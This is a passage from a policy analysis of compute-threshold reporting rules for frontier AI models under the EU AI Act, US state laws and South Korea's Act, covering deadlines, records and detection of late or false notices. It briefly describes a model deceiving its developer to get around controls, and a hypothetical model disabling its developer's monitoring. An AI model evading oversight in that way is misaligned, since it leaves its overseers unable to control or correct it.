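South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Its enforcement decree uses 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, alongside other criteria, to identify systems subject to special safety duties. The companies responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and then submit the results to the science ministry. The Act leaves the details of submission to a ministerial notice and sets no short deadline that starts when a system crosses the threshold. The ministry would learn of the crossing from the company's safety results rather than from a separate notification.

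A federal statute could replace much of the US state system, but Congress had not passed one when Pritzker signed the Illinois law. The Daily Herald reported in July 2026 that he complained Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation. The White House had instead issued an order that sought to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's article.

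California, New York and Illinois each let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has recognised as at least equivalent. Illinois will recognise a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits. A federal rule that covered only incidents would therefore replace the incident deadlines in California and New York but not in Illinois. Developers would still have to file release reports in all three states. SB 53 does not apply at all where federal law preempts it.

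### The rules side by side

In this table, "large" means more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Rule | Threshold | Trigger | Window | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | 10^25 FLOP | Model meets the threshold, or it becomes known that it will | Two weeks at most | European Commission | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Developing such a model, or intending to | Ongoing | US government | Revoked January 2025 |
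| US cloud proposal, January 2024 | Large model with potential for cyber misuse | Foreign customer's transaction, or knowledge of it | 15 calendar days | Commerce Department | Proposal only |
| US quarterly proposal, September 2024 | 10^26 operations | Training under way or planned within six months | Each quarter | Commerce Department | Proposal only |
| California, New York and Illinois: release report | 10^26 operations | Deployment | Before or at deployment | The public | California in force; others from 1 January 2027 |
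| The same three states: internal-use summary | 10^26 operations and large | Calendar | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | State office | As above |
| New York: disclosure statement | 10^26 operations and large | Developing, deploying or operating a model | Beforehand; renewed every two years | Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois: disclosure statement | 10^26 operations and large | Developing, deploying or operating a model | Beforehand; renewed every year | Emergency management agency | From 1 January 2027 |
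| California: incident report | 10^26 operations | Discovery of the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York: incident report | 10^26 operations | Determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois: incident report | 10^26 operations | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | From 1 January 2027 |
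| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP and other criteria | Safety duties for the system | Left to a ministerial notice | Science ministry | In force |

For the company with 100,000 chips, these rules lead to very different dates. Suppose it also plans to sell the model in the EU, and that quarterly reports under the 2024 proposal would be due 15 days after each quarter ends. Its calendar would look like this:

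- 15 December 2026: the EU notice, two weeks after managers approved the run
- 5 January 2027: disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, if the company is large and has none on file
- 15 January: the quarterly report
- mid-July: the first internal-use summary, if the three months run from mid-April
- 15 September: the release reports in the three states

### Calendar deadlines

A quarterly deadline makes the exact day of an event much less important. If managers approved the run on 1 December but an investigator thinks they had decided on 20 November, the report is due on 15 January either way. The disagreement matters only if the two dates fall in different quarters. In an earlier example, two careful engineers dated the same crossing 11 days apart. Since a quarter lasts about 91 days, a gap of that size would span a quarter's end roughly one time in eight.

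Under quarterly reporting, the regulator would learn of an event 15 days later if it happened on the last day of the quarter and about 106 days later if it happened on the first, with an average delay of about two months. If the company had approved its run on 2 January and started training on 16 January, its quarterly report would have been due on 15 April, the last day of a 90-day run. The EU's deadline would have been 16 January.

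The six-month look-ahead solves most of this problem for companies that plan well in advance. A planned run would become reportable six months before it started, and the report would follow within about three and a half months, so the regulator would hear of the run at least ten weeks before training began. But Erben and colleagues put the final commitment of chips at a few days to two weeks before training. If a run counted as "planned" only at that point, a quarterly report could never arrive before training began. So the rule would need to count earlier, vaguer plans, including some that the company later drops.

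Monthly reports with the same 15-day filing period would cut the longest wait to about six and a half weeks. That looks like a reasonable compromise for the few companies that train at this scale, because much of each report would repeat the last one.

### Release deadlines

A release date is the easiest trigger to prove, because anyone can check it against the launch announcement. A company might dispute whether early access for a few customers was deployment or evaluation, but those customers could help settle that.

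The regulator doesn't get a release report while the company is using the model only in-house, which in the example is the five months before launch. A company that never sold its model would never have to file one, even if the model did most of the company's research. California, New York and Illinois rely on the internal-use summaries to cover in-house use, but only large developers have to submit them.

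A well-funded start-up could fall outside nearly all of these duties. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in chip time, which a company with rich investors and few customers could afford. If it kept its model in-house and earned less than $500 million a year, it would owe no release report, internal-use summary or disclosure statement. The three states would hear about the model only after an incident. The EU rule might not apply either if the company had no plans to offer the model in Europe.

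### Incident deadlines

Incident deadlines are the shortest in these laws, and they draw the regulator's attention to cases where something has gone wrong. By then it is too late to prepare for the model and sometimes to prevent harm.

All three states use the same four-part definition of a critical safety incident:

- theft of a model's weights, or other unauthorised access or changes to them, that results in death or injury
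- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that causes more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can occur before anyone has been hurt or property damaged. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights but had not yet injured anyone with the model, the theft would not be reportable under the first item. This seems a serious omission, because a government would have the best chance of limiting the damage in the days right after the theft.

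When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. This can give authorities a warning before harm occurs, but only if the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone would not trigger this deadline either.

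Incident rules can also lead to disputes about when a developer knew of an incident. Suppose a model disables part of its developer's monitoring on 1 June, an engineer finds suspicious logs on 10 June, and a review concludes on 20 June that this was a critical safety incident. In California, the report is due on 25 June if finding the logs counts as discovering the incident, and on 5 July if discovery came only with the review's conclusion.

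In New York, the 72-hour deadline would fall on 23 June if counted from the review's conclusion, or on 13 June if counted from the discovery of the logs, provided they already supported a reasonable belief. The law joins these two triggers with "or" and doesn't specify that the earlier one governs, although that is the natural reading of a rule meant to produce prompt reports. Illinois removed the doubt by using only the reasonable-belief trigger. Its developers can't gain time by waiting for a formal conclusion, but they can still dispute how much the logs showed.

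## What must be recorded and what must be reported

The outcome of a dispute about when a developer knew something about an incident or a training run depends on the logs, budgets and messages the developer kept. The AI Act has separate rules on what a provider must keep and what it must send. A notification is a report the developer must send without being asked, a record is information it must create and keep but hand over only on request, and a publication is open to anyone.

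A company can meet one of these duties and fail another. It breaks Article 52 if it never notifies the Commission, even if its logs are perfect. Deleting the logs after filing on time may leave it unable to show that it met the deadline.

### The EU duties

According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation and publish a summary of the model's training content, but only providers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission. The legal text on the Commission's *Article 53* page also requires providers to prepare documentation for companies that build products on the model.

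| Document | Type | Who gets it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 52 notice | Notification | The Commission | Within two weeks, unasked |
| Technical documentation under Annex XI | Record | The AI Office, and national authorities through it | On request |
| Information for companies building on the model | Supplied to customers | Those companies | Unasked, with more on request |
| Summary of training content | Publication | Anyone | Once the model is on the market |

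The technical documentation is the main record. Annex XI requires it to cover the computational resources used in training, the training time, "other relevant details" of the training, the design of the model and the training process, and known or estimated energy consumption. The public summary describes the content used to train the model, and Article 53 doesn't require it to include a compute figure.

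The notice and the technical documentation can both include a compute figure, which is probably why people confuse the two documents. The figure in the notice is usually a forecast, while the documentation should give the amount the provider actually used. The provider has to keep the documentation up to date, but the AI Office sees it only if it asks.

Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories normally have at most 14 days to answer a customer's request for further information about a model. This deadline is separate from the two-week period related to thresholds.

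### Why a notice doesn't show that it is late

In its guidelines, the Commission doesn't ask for the date when a provider first estimated its compute. The company with 20,000 chips could therefore have sent the same notice, "2.0 × 10^25 FLOP" and a paragraph on method, on 20 February, when it would have been on time, or on 18 June, when it would have been nearly four months late.

The notice would be much more useful if it also had to give the date on which the provider first expected to pass the threshold. A late provider would then have to admit the delay or make a false statement. Article 52 requires "the information necessary to demonstrate" that the model meets the threshold, which doesn't clearly include this date, so the Commission may have to ask for it separately.

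The final compute total shows that a model crossed the threshold, but not when. Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days and ends at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At a steady pace, the model crosses 10^25 at the end of day 45. If the company instead uses half as many chips for the first 60 days as for the last 30, the model crosses at the end of day 60. The two dates are 15 days apart, which is longer than the whole reporting window.

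### Records that date a crossing

An outsider trying to reconstruct the date would want seven kinds of record. The table compares them with the EU's legal requirements and with the documentation annex in the study by Erben and colleagues, which lists what providers should keep ready for a regulator.

| Record | What it helps to date | In the study's annex? | In EU law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget, with its approval date | When managers knew the plan | Chips for each training phase, but no approval date | Not named |
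| Dated forecasts of the total | When the company first expected to cross | Method and assumptions, but no dates | One estimate in the notice, if a notice is due |
| Chip-hours for each day | The day of the crossing | Training duration only | Training time only |
| Utilisation | The day of the crossing | Yes, both expected and measured | Not named, but arguably a "relevant detail" |
| Token counts at saved checkpoints | The day of the crossing, by a second method | No | Not named |
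| Logs of later fine-tuning | Crossings after pre-training | Partly, since it covers each phase | An updated total, but no daily log |
| Dated test results | When the company learned of a new ability | No | Results, but no dates named |

The annex would let a regulator check the size of a training run fairly well. It also requires the model's architecture, including the number of parameters, so the regulator could compare the hardware estimate with one based on the model's design. But the regulator couldn't reliably tell when the run crossed the threshold, because the annex requires only the length of training and not a daily record.

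Erben and colleagues proposed a timeline for the notice, but their annex doesn't include it. They give two sections of Meta's Llama 3 paper as an example of the technical detail they want from a provider, though they note that those sections omit specific training timelines. So even a very detailed public account of a training run can lack the dates needed to enforce a deadline.

The guidelines come closer to requiring a daily log for models below the threshold, because they tell providers to monitor actual and expected compute closely. But an engineer could monitor compute by checking a dashboard every morning without keeping a record.

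Open-source models create a larger gap. Article 53 exempts a provider from the technical documentation if it releases its model under a free licence and publishes the weights and certain other information, unless the model poses systemic risk. A provider with an open model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore have no legal duty to document its compute. If further training takes the model over 10^25 FLOP, the exemption ends and the provider needs a record of the training it did while exempt. A provider that close to the threshold should therefore keep its training logs even while it is exempt.

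Companies that modify someone else's model need figures for both their own compute and the original developer's to apply the one-third test. The European Commission limits their documentation to the modification, so it covers only their own compute. They can expect the original developer to tell them the number of parameters, but the Commission's summary of what the developer should share doesn't mention training compute.

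The Commission could fix much of this without a new law. Article 53 allows it to adopt delegated acts on how providers measure compute and energy use, so that their documentation is "comparable and verifiable". The Commission can also amend Annex XI in light of technological developments. The power to amend seems better suited to adding a dated log, since a rule on how to calculate a total may not require providers to save a daily figure. Erben and colleagues want the paperwork for a notice to be proportionate to its purpose, and a log with one line a day would easily meet that standard.

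### Forecasts, running counts and later estimates

A forecast made before training is evidence of what the company expected. If a planning document from 8 February gives a total of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the company can hardly claim it learned of the crossing in June. The forecast can't prove that the model crossed the threshold, because the company might have stopped the run early. A low forecast is also weak evidence if nobody can tell when the company wrote it or whether someone changed it later.

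A running count of training compute is the best evidence of when a model crossed the threshold. If the company updates it daily, the count shows the day the total passed 10^25 FLOP, although an error in the method affects every entry. If the company overestimates utilisation by 10 per cent throughout, for example, the log will put the crossing too early. The count is less useful for showing what managers knew, because they may never have looked at it, though that would be a poor excuse given the monitoring that the guidelines ask for.

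A later estimate can show that a model is above the threshold and, if the chip logs survive, may also show when it crossed. An estimate from parameters and tokens alone gives only the total compute. Neither kind of estimate can show what the company expected before training. The person making the estimate also knows which answer would suit the company, and may choose the method that gives it.

For some older models, estimates made later are still adequate. If a model was on the EU market before August 2025, the 2027 compliance date applies regardless of when the model crossed the threshold. The provider needs to know whether total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but the notice doesn't depend on the exact day of the crossing in 2023 or 2024.

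### An honest forecast that turned out too low

Suppose a company plans a model below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, trains it on 8,192 H100 chips and later decides to continue training. Its log gives the compute used so far and the total the company expects to use, both in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold is 10.

| Date | Event | Used so far | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January | Managers approve the budget | 0 | 8.6 |
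| 2 February | Pre-training starts | 0 | 8.6 |
| 16 February | Routine count | 3.9 | 8.6 |
| 2 March | Pre-training ends | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| 30 March | Planned fine-tuning ends | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 9 April | Researchers propose a second round of fine-tuning | 8.7 | 11.3 if managers approve |
| 14 April | Managers approve it | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| 20 April | The second round starts | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| 22 April | The company notifies the Commission | 9.0 | 11.3 |
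| 29 April | The total passes 10^25 | 10.0 | 11.3 |

The company can show that it expected to stay below the threshold until April. If its knowledge dates from the managers' approval, the notice was due on 28 April and arrived six days early. An investigator might argue that the crossing was already reasonably likely when the researchers made their proposal on 9 April. In that case, the notice was due on 23 April and still arrived on time.

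If the company had kept only its latest forecast, replacing 8.6 with 11.3 in the January file, it would appear to have expected to cross the threshold from the start. The two-week reporting period would then seem to have begun on 21 January, and the notice would look 11 weeks late. Keeping the old forecasts helps the regulator and also lets an honest company show that it reported on time.

A dishonest company could write a low forecast in January while planning a larger run. An investigator would compare the forecast with other documents from the same month. At the speed of this pre-training run, the forecast 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 31 days, so the forecast would look doubtful if the company had reserved the chips for four months and had no other use for them. The company should therefore also log the assumptions behind the forecast, including the number of chips, the expected utilisation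 and the amount of training data.

Some crossings don't result from a decision like the one on 14 April. The company might generate more synthetic data than planned, raising the expected total from 9.4 to 9.8 and then 10.1 over three weeks. With weekly forecasts, the log would show to within a week when the company could first have known that the model would cross the threshold.

### How long to keep the records

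Article 53 requires providers to keep their technical documentation up to date but doesn't set a retention period. Article 54 does set one for the EU representative that a provider from outside the EU normally has to appoint. The representative must keep a copy of the documentation available for ten years after the model goes on the market.

The Code of Practice goes further for its signatories:

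- Under the transparency chapter, they keep earlier versions of the model documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market.
- Records of safety and risk management must last at least ten years, and incident reports at least five, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Keeping earlier versions only partly solves the problem of the overwritten forecast. Signatories must have the documentation ready when they place the model on the market, so a planning file from months before launch may not count as a version of that documentation. If a model never reaches the market, the ten-year retention period never starts.

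Signatories also promise to keep the documentation as evidence of compliance and to protect it from "unintended alterations". When a deadline is disputed, deliberate alterations are the greater worry. A company could address this by sending the AI Office a hash of its log every week. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. A matching hash would show that the company hadn't rewritten the log since sending the hash, but not that the entries were true when the company made them.

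The American retention rule is narrower, covering only information that developers redact from their published documents. California's SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. New York and Illinois built their laws on the same template, so a developer working in all three states should plan on keeping this information for at least five years. Release reports don't have to state training compute, so the five-year rule doesn't require a developer to keep its compute logs.

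### Trade secrets

A daily compute log is commercially sensitive because it shows how large a company's cluster is and how well the company runs it. Even two summary figures can be enough for a rival to estimate the cluster's size. A rival that knew a model took 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days, and guessed that it was trained on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, could work out that the company had about 7,500 of them.

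The AI Act protects trade secrets mostly by limiting who sees them. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a system in which more sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality. Article 53 expressly covers trade secrets and requires the authorities to keep them confidential, so a provider can't refuse to give the AI Office its technical documentation merely because it contains trade secrets. The provider can withhold more from its customers, because its duty to inform them is subject to the protection of trade secrets.

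Article 78, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, protects the confidentiality of business information and source code, except in cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, which allows some disclosures made in the public interest to expose wrongdoing. The European Commission's *Recital 167* adds national security and the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings to the interests that authorities should protect.

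These protections make it easier to demand detailed logs, but they also leave the AI Office as almost the only body that can check a date. The Commission could help outsiders check a little more by including the date each notice arrived in its public list of systemic-risk models. Trade secrecy is a good reason to omit compute figures and training times, but it applies much less to notice dates, because a rival could learn almost nothing from them about the size of the cluster.

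## Finding late, false and missing notifications

The AI Office gets its notices from providers and can ask for their records, so a provider that wants to mislead it controls most of the evidence. Erben and colleagues divide checking into two problems, detecting providers that declare too low a figure and detecting those that train a large model and declare nothing. The two-week rule adds a third, because a provider can send an accurate figure months late.

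| Method | Can it show that a model crossed? | Can it date the crossing to within two weeks? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two estimates | Yes, if the total is well above the threshold | Only with dated logs |
| Cloud companies' usage data | Usually | Yes, for fast training runs |
| Registers of computing clusters | No, only who could have trained such a model | No |
| Benchmark scores | Only for models far above the threshold | No |
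| Counters built into chips | Yes | Yes, but no working system exists |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, if they have dated documents |

### Comparing two estimates

The easiest check is to estimate a training run's compute twice, once from the hardware and once from the model's design, and compare the totals. Erben and colleagues consider this highly feasible because the AI Office can already demand the inputs. The office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

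Suppose a developer answers such a request by declaring 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. It also discloses that the model has 150 billion parameters and that the training data came to 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual formula for a dense model then gives:

6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 75 per cent more than the declared figure and well over the threshold. But the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent. If the AI Office allows its own estimate the same margin, the two figures are compatible with these totals:

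| Estimate | Lowest true total | Highest true total |
|---|---|---|
| Declared: 8 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| Implied: 1.4 × 10^25 | 9.8 × 10^24 | 1.82 × 10^25 |

The ranges overlap slightly. If the true total were 9.9 × 10^24, both estimates would be within the permitted error, and the developer would have had no duty to notify. The mismatch alone therefore doesn't prove a violation. If the developer had declared 7.5 × 10^24, the ranges would not have overlapped, and at least one estimate would have been outside the permitted error.

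The AI Office would next ask what explains the gap. The explanation could be innocent if the model uses only 85 billion of its parameters for each token, because the formula then gives 8 × 10^24, the same as the declared figure. It would be more suspicious if the developer had based its hardware estimate on 23 per cent utilisation when the chips achieved 40 per cent.

If the developer confirms that the model is dense and was trained on all 15.6 trillion tokens, the 30 per cent margin no longer matters much. The simple formula was only about 6 per cent off for Llama 3.1 405B, so the true total is probably close to 1.4 × 10^25, and the developer should have notified.

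Finding the date a model crossed the threshold takes more information. This model would have passed 10^25 FLOP after about 11.1 trillion tokens, or 71 per cent of the way through training, which is day 43 of a steady 60-day run. The AI Office would need the start date and some evidence of the pace of training, which the technical documentation may not include.

Erben and colleagues treat estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. That is very lenient, given that they found an average gap of 1.4 times and cite a maximum of about two. A developer could declare 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 7 × 10^25, and the gap would still be less than tenfold. Erben and colleagues would also count a conflict with the developer's other disclosures as evidence, which helps, but it would be sensible to demand an explanation for any gap larger than twofold.

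Energy use provides a third estimate of a training run's compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind a large public database of AI models, gives a formula for power draw that includes servers and cooling. By that formula, each H100 in a cluster draws up to about 1.4 kilowatts. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP would use about 7.7 gigawatt-hours, and a run of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP would use about 13.5 gigawatt-hours. A developer that reported using 13.5 gigawatt-hours could still claim the smaller run by saying that its chips had run at only 23 per cent utilisation. The energy check is therefore better at exposing hidden chips than false claims about utilisation.

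All three estimates rely on the provider's own information, so a company that falsified its parameters, chip logs and energy use to agree with each other would pass every comparison. Erben and colleagues point out that direct verification would require the authority or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

### Cloud companies' records

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company has records of how many it rented, how they were connected and how long they ran, because it needs this information for billing. A customer that ran tens of thousands of closely connected chips for two months was probably training a large model.

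These records give only an upper limit on the training compute, since the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. The cloud company may also not know the utilisation. Epoch AI puts this at 30 to 50 per cent for typical large runs, which is narrow enough to date some crossings:

| Chips running from 1 March | Crossing at 50 per cent | Crossing at 30 per cent | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
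| 100,000 H100s | 3 March | 4 March | Under 2 days |
| 16,384 H100s | 15 March | 24 March | About 10 days |
| 20,000 A100s | 7 April | 1 May | About 25 days |

Cloud records can therefore date the crossing to within two weeks for the two faster clusters, but not for the company with 20,000 A100s. The AI Office could narrow the range for that company by getting the utilisation rate from the developer.

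The rental contract might be more useful than the usage data, because it is evidence of what the company planned. If the company signed a contract on 8 February for 20,000 A100s from March to May, it had booked enough computing for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. The company could argue that it meant to use many of the chips to serve customers, but the AI Office would have a dated document from outside the company, which is rare in disputes about what a company knew.

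Cloud companies could help to find undeclared runs by checking their customers, much as banks do to combat money laundering. They would identify anyone with access to large amounts of computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal for cloud companies to track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold. A warning at 80 per cent would be dated and would normally arrive before the customer crossed the threshold.

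A customer could avoid the warnings by splitting its work between several cloud companies. Ansari cites a theoretical model in which a developer hides a training run of 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. The cloud companies would have to share information to catch this. A developer that owns its data centres has no outside cloud company to report it.

Software can help distinguish AI training from other computing jobs. In one set of tests that Ansari reports, it identified training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. That could still produce many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 large jobs were training runs and the software was wrong 5 per cent of the time on every type of job, it would flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software works when customers try to disguise their training.

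The legal obstacles are larger than the technical ones. Erben and colleagues note that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the AI Office would need help from other governments or the power to enforce EU law abroad. As an alternative, they suggest encouraging providers to ask their cloud companies for usage data as proof of compliance. This would help honest providers defend their dates but would not expose dishonest ones, which would not ask for the data.

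### Registers of large clusters

A regulator could keep a map of large computing clusters and their owners. Erben and colleagues list several sources for it, including company announcements, compulsory reports by owners and records of large chip sales. Meta, for instance, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. As a last resort, governments could look for hidden clusters using satellite images, heat detection and electricity data.

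The revoked American order required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. That limit would be far too high for the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which a cluster of 16,384 H100s can pass in under three weeks.

A European register would need to include any cluster that could reach 10^25 FLOP in a normal training run. Doing so in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation takes a theoretical peak of about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 3,250 H100s. A register limit set at that peak would be about 30 times lower than the American one, and the register would include many more clusters that never train a model above the threshold.

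A register would help the AI Office decide whom to question because it shows who had the means to train a large model, but it does not show what the owner did with the chips. A model trained entirely on one cluster could not have crossed the threshold before that cluster started operating. If the developer did no further training, the model could not have crossed it after release. Those two dates could be many months apart.

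A large training run draws high power steadily for weeks, so hourly electricity readings might reveal when it began. Ansari rates power monitoring as usable today for coarse detection. But climate simulations and other heavy computing can look similar, and he found no published study of how often this leads to false detections of AI training.

### Benchmark scores and public estimates

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, so an outsider can estimate a model's training compute from its scores. Epoch AI does this by fitting a curve to the scores and training compute of models whose compute is known. Once a model is available, this method needs no cooperation from the developer.

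When Epoch AI tested the benchmark method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator that relied on this estimate would have wrongly concluded that the model had crossed the EU threshold.

The method is less reliable for newer models. Epoch AI doesn't use it for reasoning models, whose extra computation while answering can raise their scores. Better training methods also raise scores without extra compute, so a curve based on older models tends to overestimate the compute used to train newer ones. A finished model's scores also can't be used to work out when it passed the threshold during training.

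Outsiders can estimate training compute more accurately when they know something about the training run. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, whose newest entries date from mid-2025, contains 33 models. Epoch AI labels nine of the estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative, and gives no figure for eight of the speculative ones. It also names 22 models that are probably below the threshold but which it cannot confidently rule out.

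The database behind the list uses three levels of confidence, each with a 90 per cent interval. Dividing or multiplying the estimate by the stated factor gives the ends of the interval, which shows how high an estimate must be before the whole interval lies above the EU threshold:

| Epoch AI's confidence level | Possible error | Estimate needed to clear 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 3 × 10^25 |
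| Likely | 10 times | 10^26 |
| Speculative | 31 times | 3.1 × 10^26 |

Epoch AI gives its estimate of GPT-4's training compute as an example of a speculative one, because it rests on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. The central figure is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but the interval for a speculative rating runs from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Even less information is public about the newest closed models. No formal estimate of training compute appears to have been published for any closed frontier model of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, updated to 24 November 2026, lists new work on chips, spending and computing capacity but no such estimate. In a July 2026 summary, Epoch AI still listed xAI's 2025 model, Grok 4, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

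*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, gives an informal guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a model that is "probably" Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. This is weak evidence for the exact amount, but the guess would have to be 130 times too high for the model to fall below the EU threshold. For the largest developers, even a poor estimate can show that a crossing is very likely.

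Models near 10^25 FLOP are the hard cases, and outsiders are likely to know less about them as time passes. Epoch AI expects its counts to miss more models as a threshold falls further behind the frontier, because smaller models attract less attention and their developers publish less about them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) introduces estimates of the total computing capacity of five leading developers. These estimates help to show which companies could train a very large model, but not how much compute went into each model.

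### Checks built into the hardware

Chips that kept a trustworthy count of their own operations would solve much of the problem. Ansari's April 2026 paper reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling AI chip use and rates how close each is to working. Some have more than one rating because a simple version is ready before a secure one.

| Rating | Examples relevant to reporting |
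|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, software that recognises training on cooperative systems, coarse power monitoring, physical inspection |
| Near-term | Customer checks, chip registers, tracking chips' locations by software |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained |
| Speculative | Requiring several parties to approve a training run cryptographically |

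Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical way to check that a figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. The AI Office can compare documents, but it has no chip readings that are protected from tampering by the provider.

Nvidia's H100 already contains counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a company that wants to cheat, because the company's staff can access them through the chip's firmware. He thinks they could still be useful in the near term where companies cooperate.

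Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide enough use. If work had started when his paper appeared, they would be common between late 2031 and early 2034, by which time the EU's threshold may have changed.

One proposal would be especially good for establishing when a model crossed a threshold. During training, the chip's firmware would regularly save a copy of the model's weights, calculate a hash of it and send the hash to a server that the regulator trusts. Inspectors could later rerun parts of the training to check that the saved copies were genuine. The arrival times of the hashes would show how far training had got on each day, and the developer couldn't backdate them. The proposal still needs research, and it wouldn't show when the developer knew that the model would cross the threshold.

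Physical inspection is possible now, but inspectors can directly observe only what is there during the visit. An inspector who visits in June can count the chips and see what is running, but has to rely on stored logs to learn what the chips did in April.

Ansari based his ratings on published work and took the more cautious view when sources disagreed. He didn't build or test any of the mechanisms. Erben and colleagues had similarly concluded in 2025 that the most ambitious mechanism, comprehensive monitoring built into chips, could be highly effective but that the technology was not available.

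### Whistleblowers and complaints

An employee can supply evidence that hardware measurements do not contain. Suppose the company with 20,000 chips notifies on 18 June and claims that it learned of the crossing on 11 June, when an engineer totalled the logs. A colleague could send the AI Office the plan that managers approved on 8 February, which included an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the plan is genuine, it would establish 8 February as the date of knowledge.

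The employee wouldn't need to know whether the company had filed a notice, because the AI Office knows which notices it has received. An engineer who has no contact with the legal team may still know the compute total, which the Office could compare with its records.

The AI Office has three channels for outside reports:

| Channel | Available | Who can use it | Anonymous? | Does it cover a missing notice? |
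|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | Since 24 November 2025 | People professionally connected to a provider | Yes | Yes |
| General complaints tool | By 31 July 2026 | Individuals and organisations | No | No, it covers certain AI systems |
| Channel for downstream providers | Since 31 July 2026 | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model | No | Not directly |

Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025) shows that the whistleblower tool is older than the other two. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) says that contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it, as well as employees. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page invites reports of any violation of the AI Act by these providers, which would include a breach of Article 52. Users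 can attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names.

Whistleblowers gained legal protection against retaliation only on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). For the tool's first eight months, its users had to rely mainly on anonymity. Staying anonymous can be difficult when only a handful of people have seen a training budget, because the source may be identifiable from the document.

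The other two channels are poorly suited to complaints about the two-week rule. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* handles complaints about AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence and excludes the main duties of model providers. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers Articles 53 to 55, but the duty to notify is in Article 52.

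A downstream company could still expose a missing notice indirectly. It might complain under Article 55 that its supplier had not assessed the systemic risks of a very large model, and the AI Office could then find that it had never received a notice for that model. But the company would be formally complaining about a supplier it depends on. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the supplier can get access to the file when defending itself, so it might learn who complained.

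## Can a short fixed deadline be enforced?

To fine a company for notifying late, the European Commission has to show when the two weeks began, that the notice came after they ended, and that the company was at fault. Cloud contracts and whistleblowers can supply some of the proof, but the company holds most of it.

### The case against

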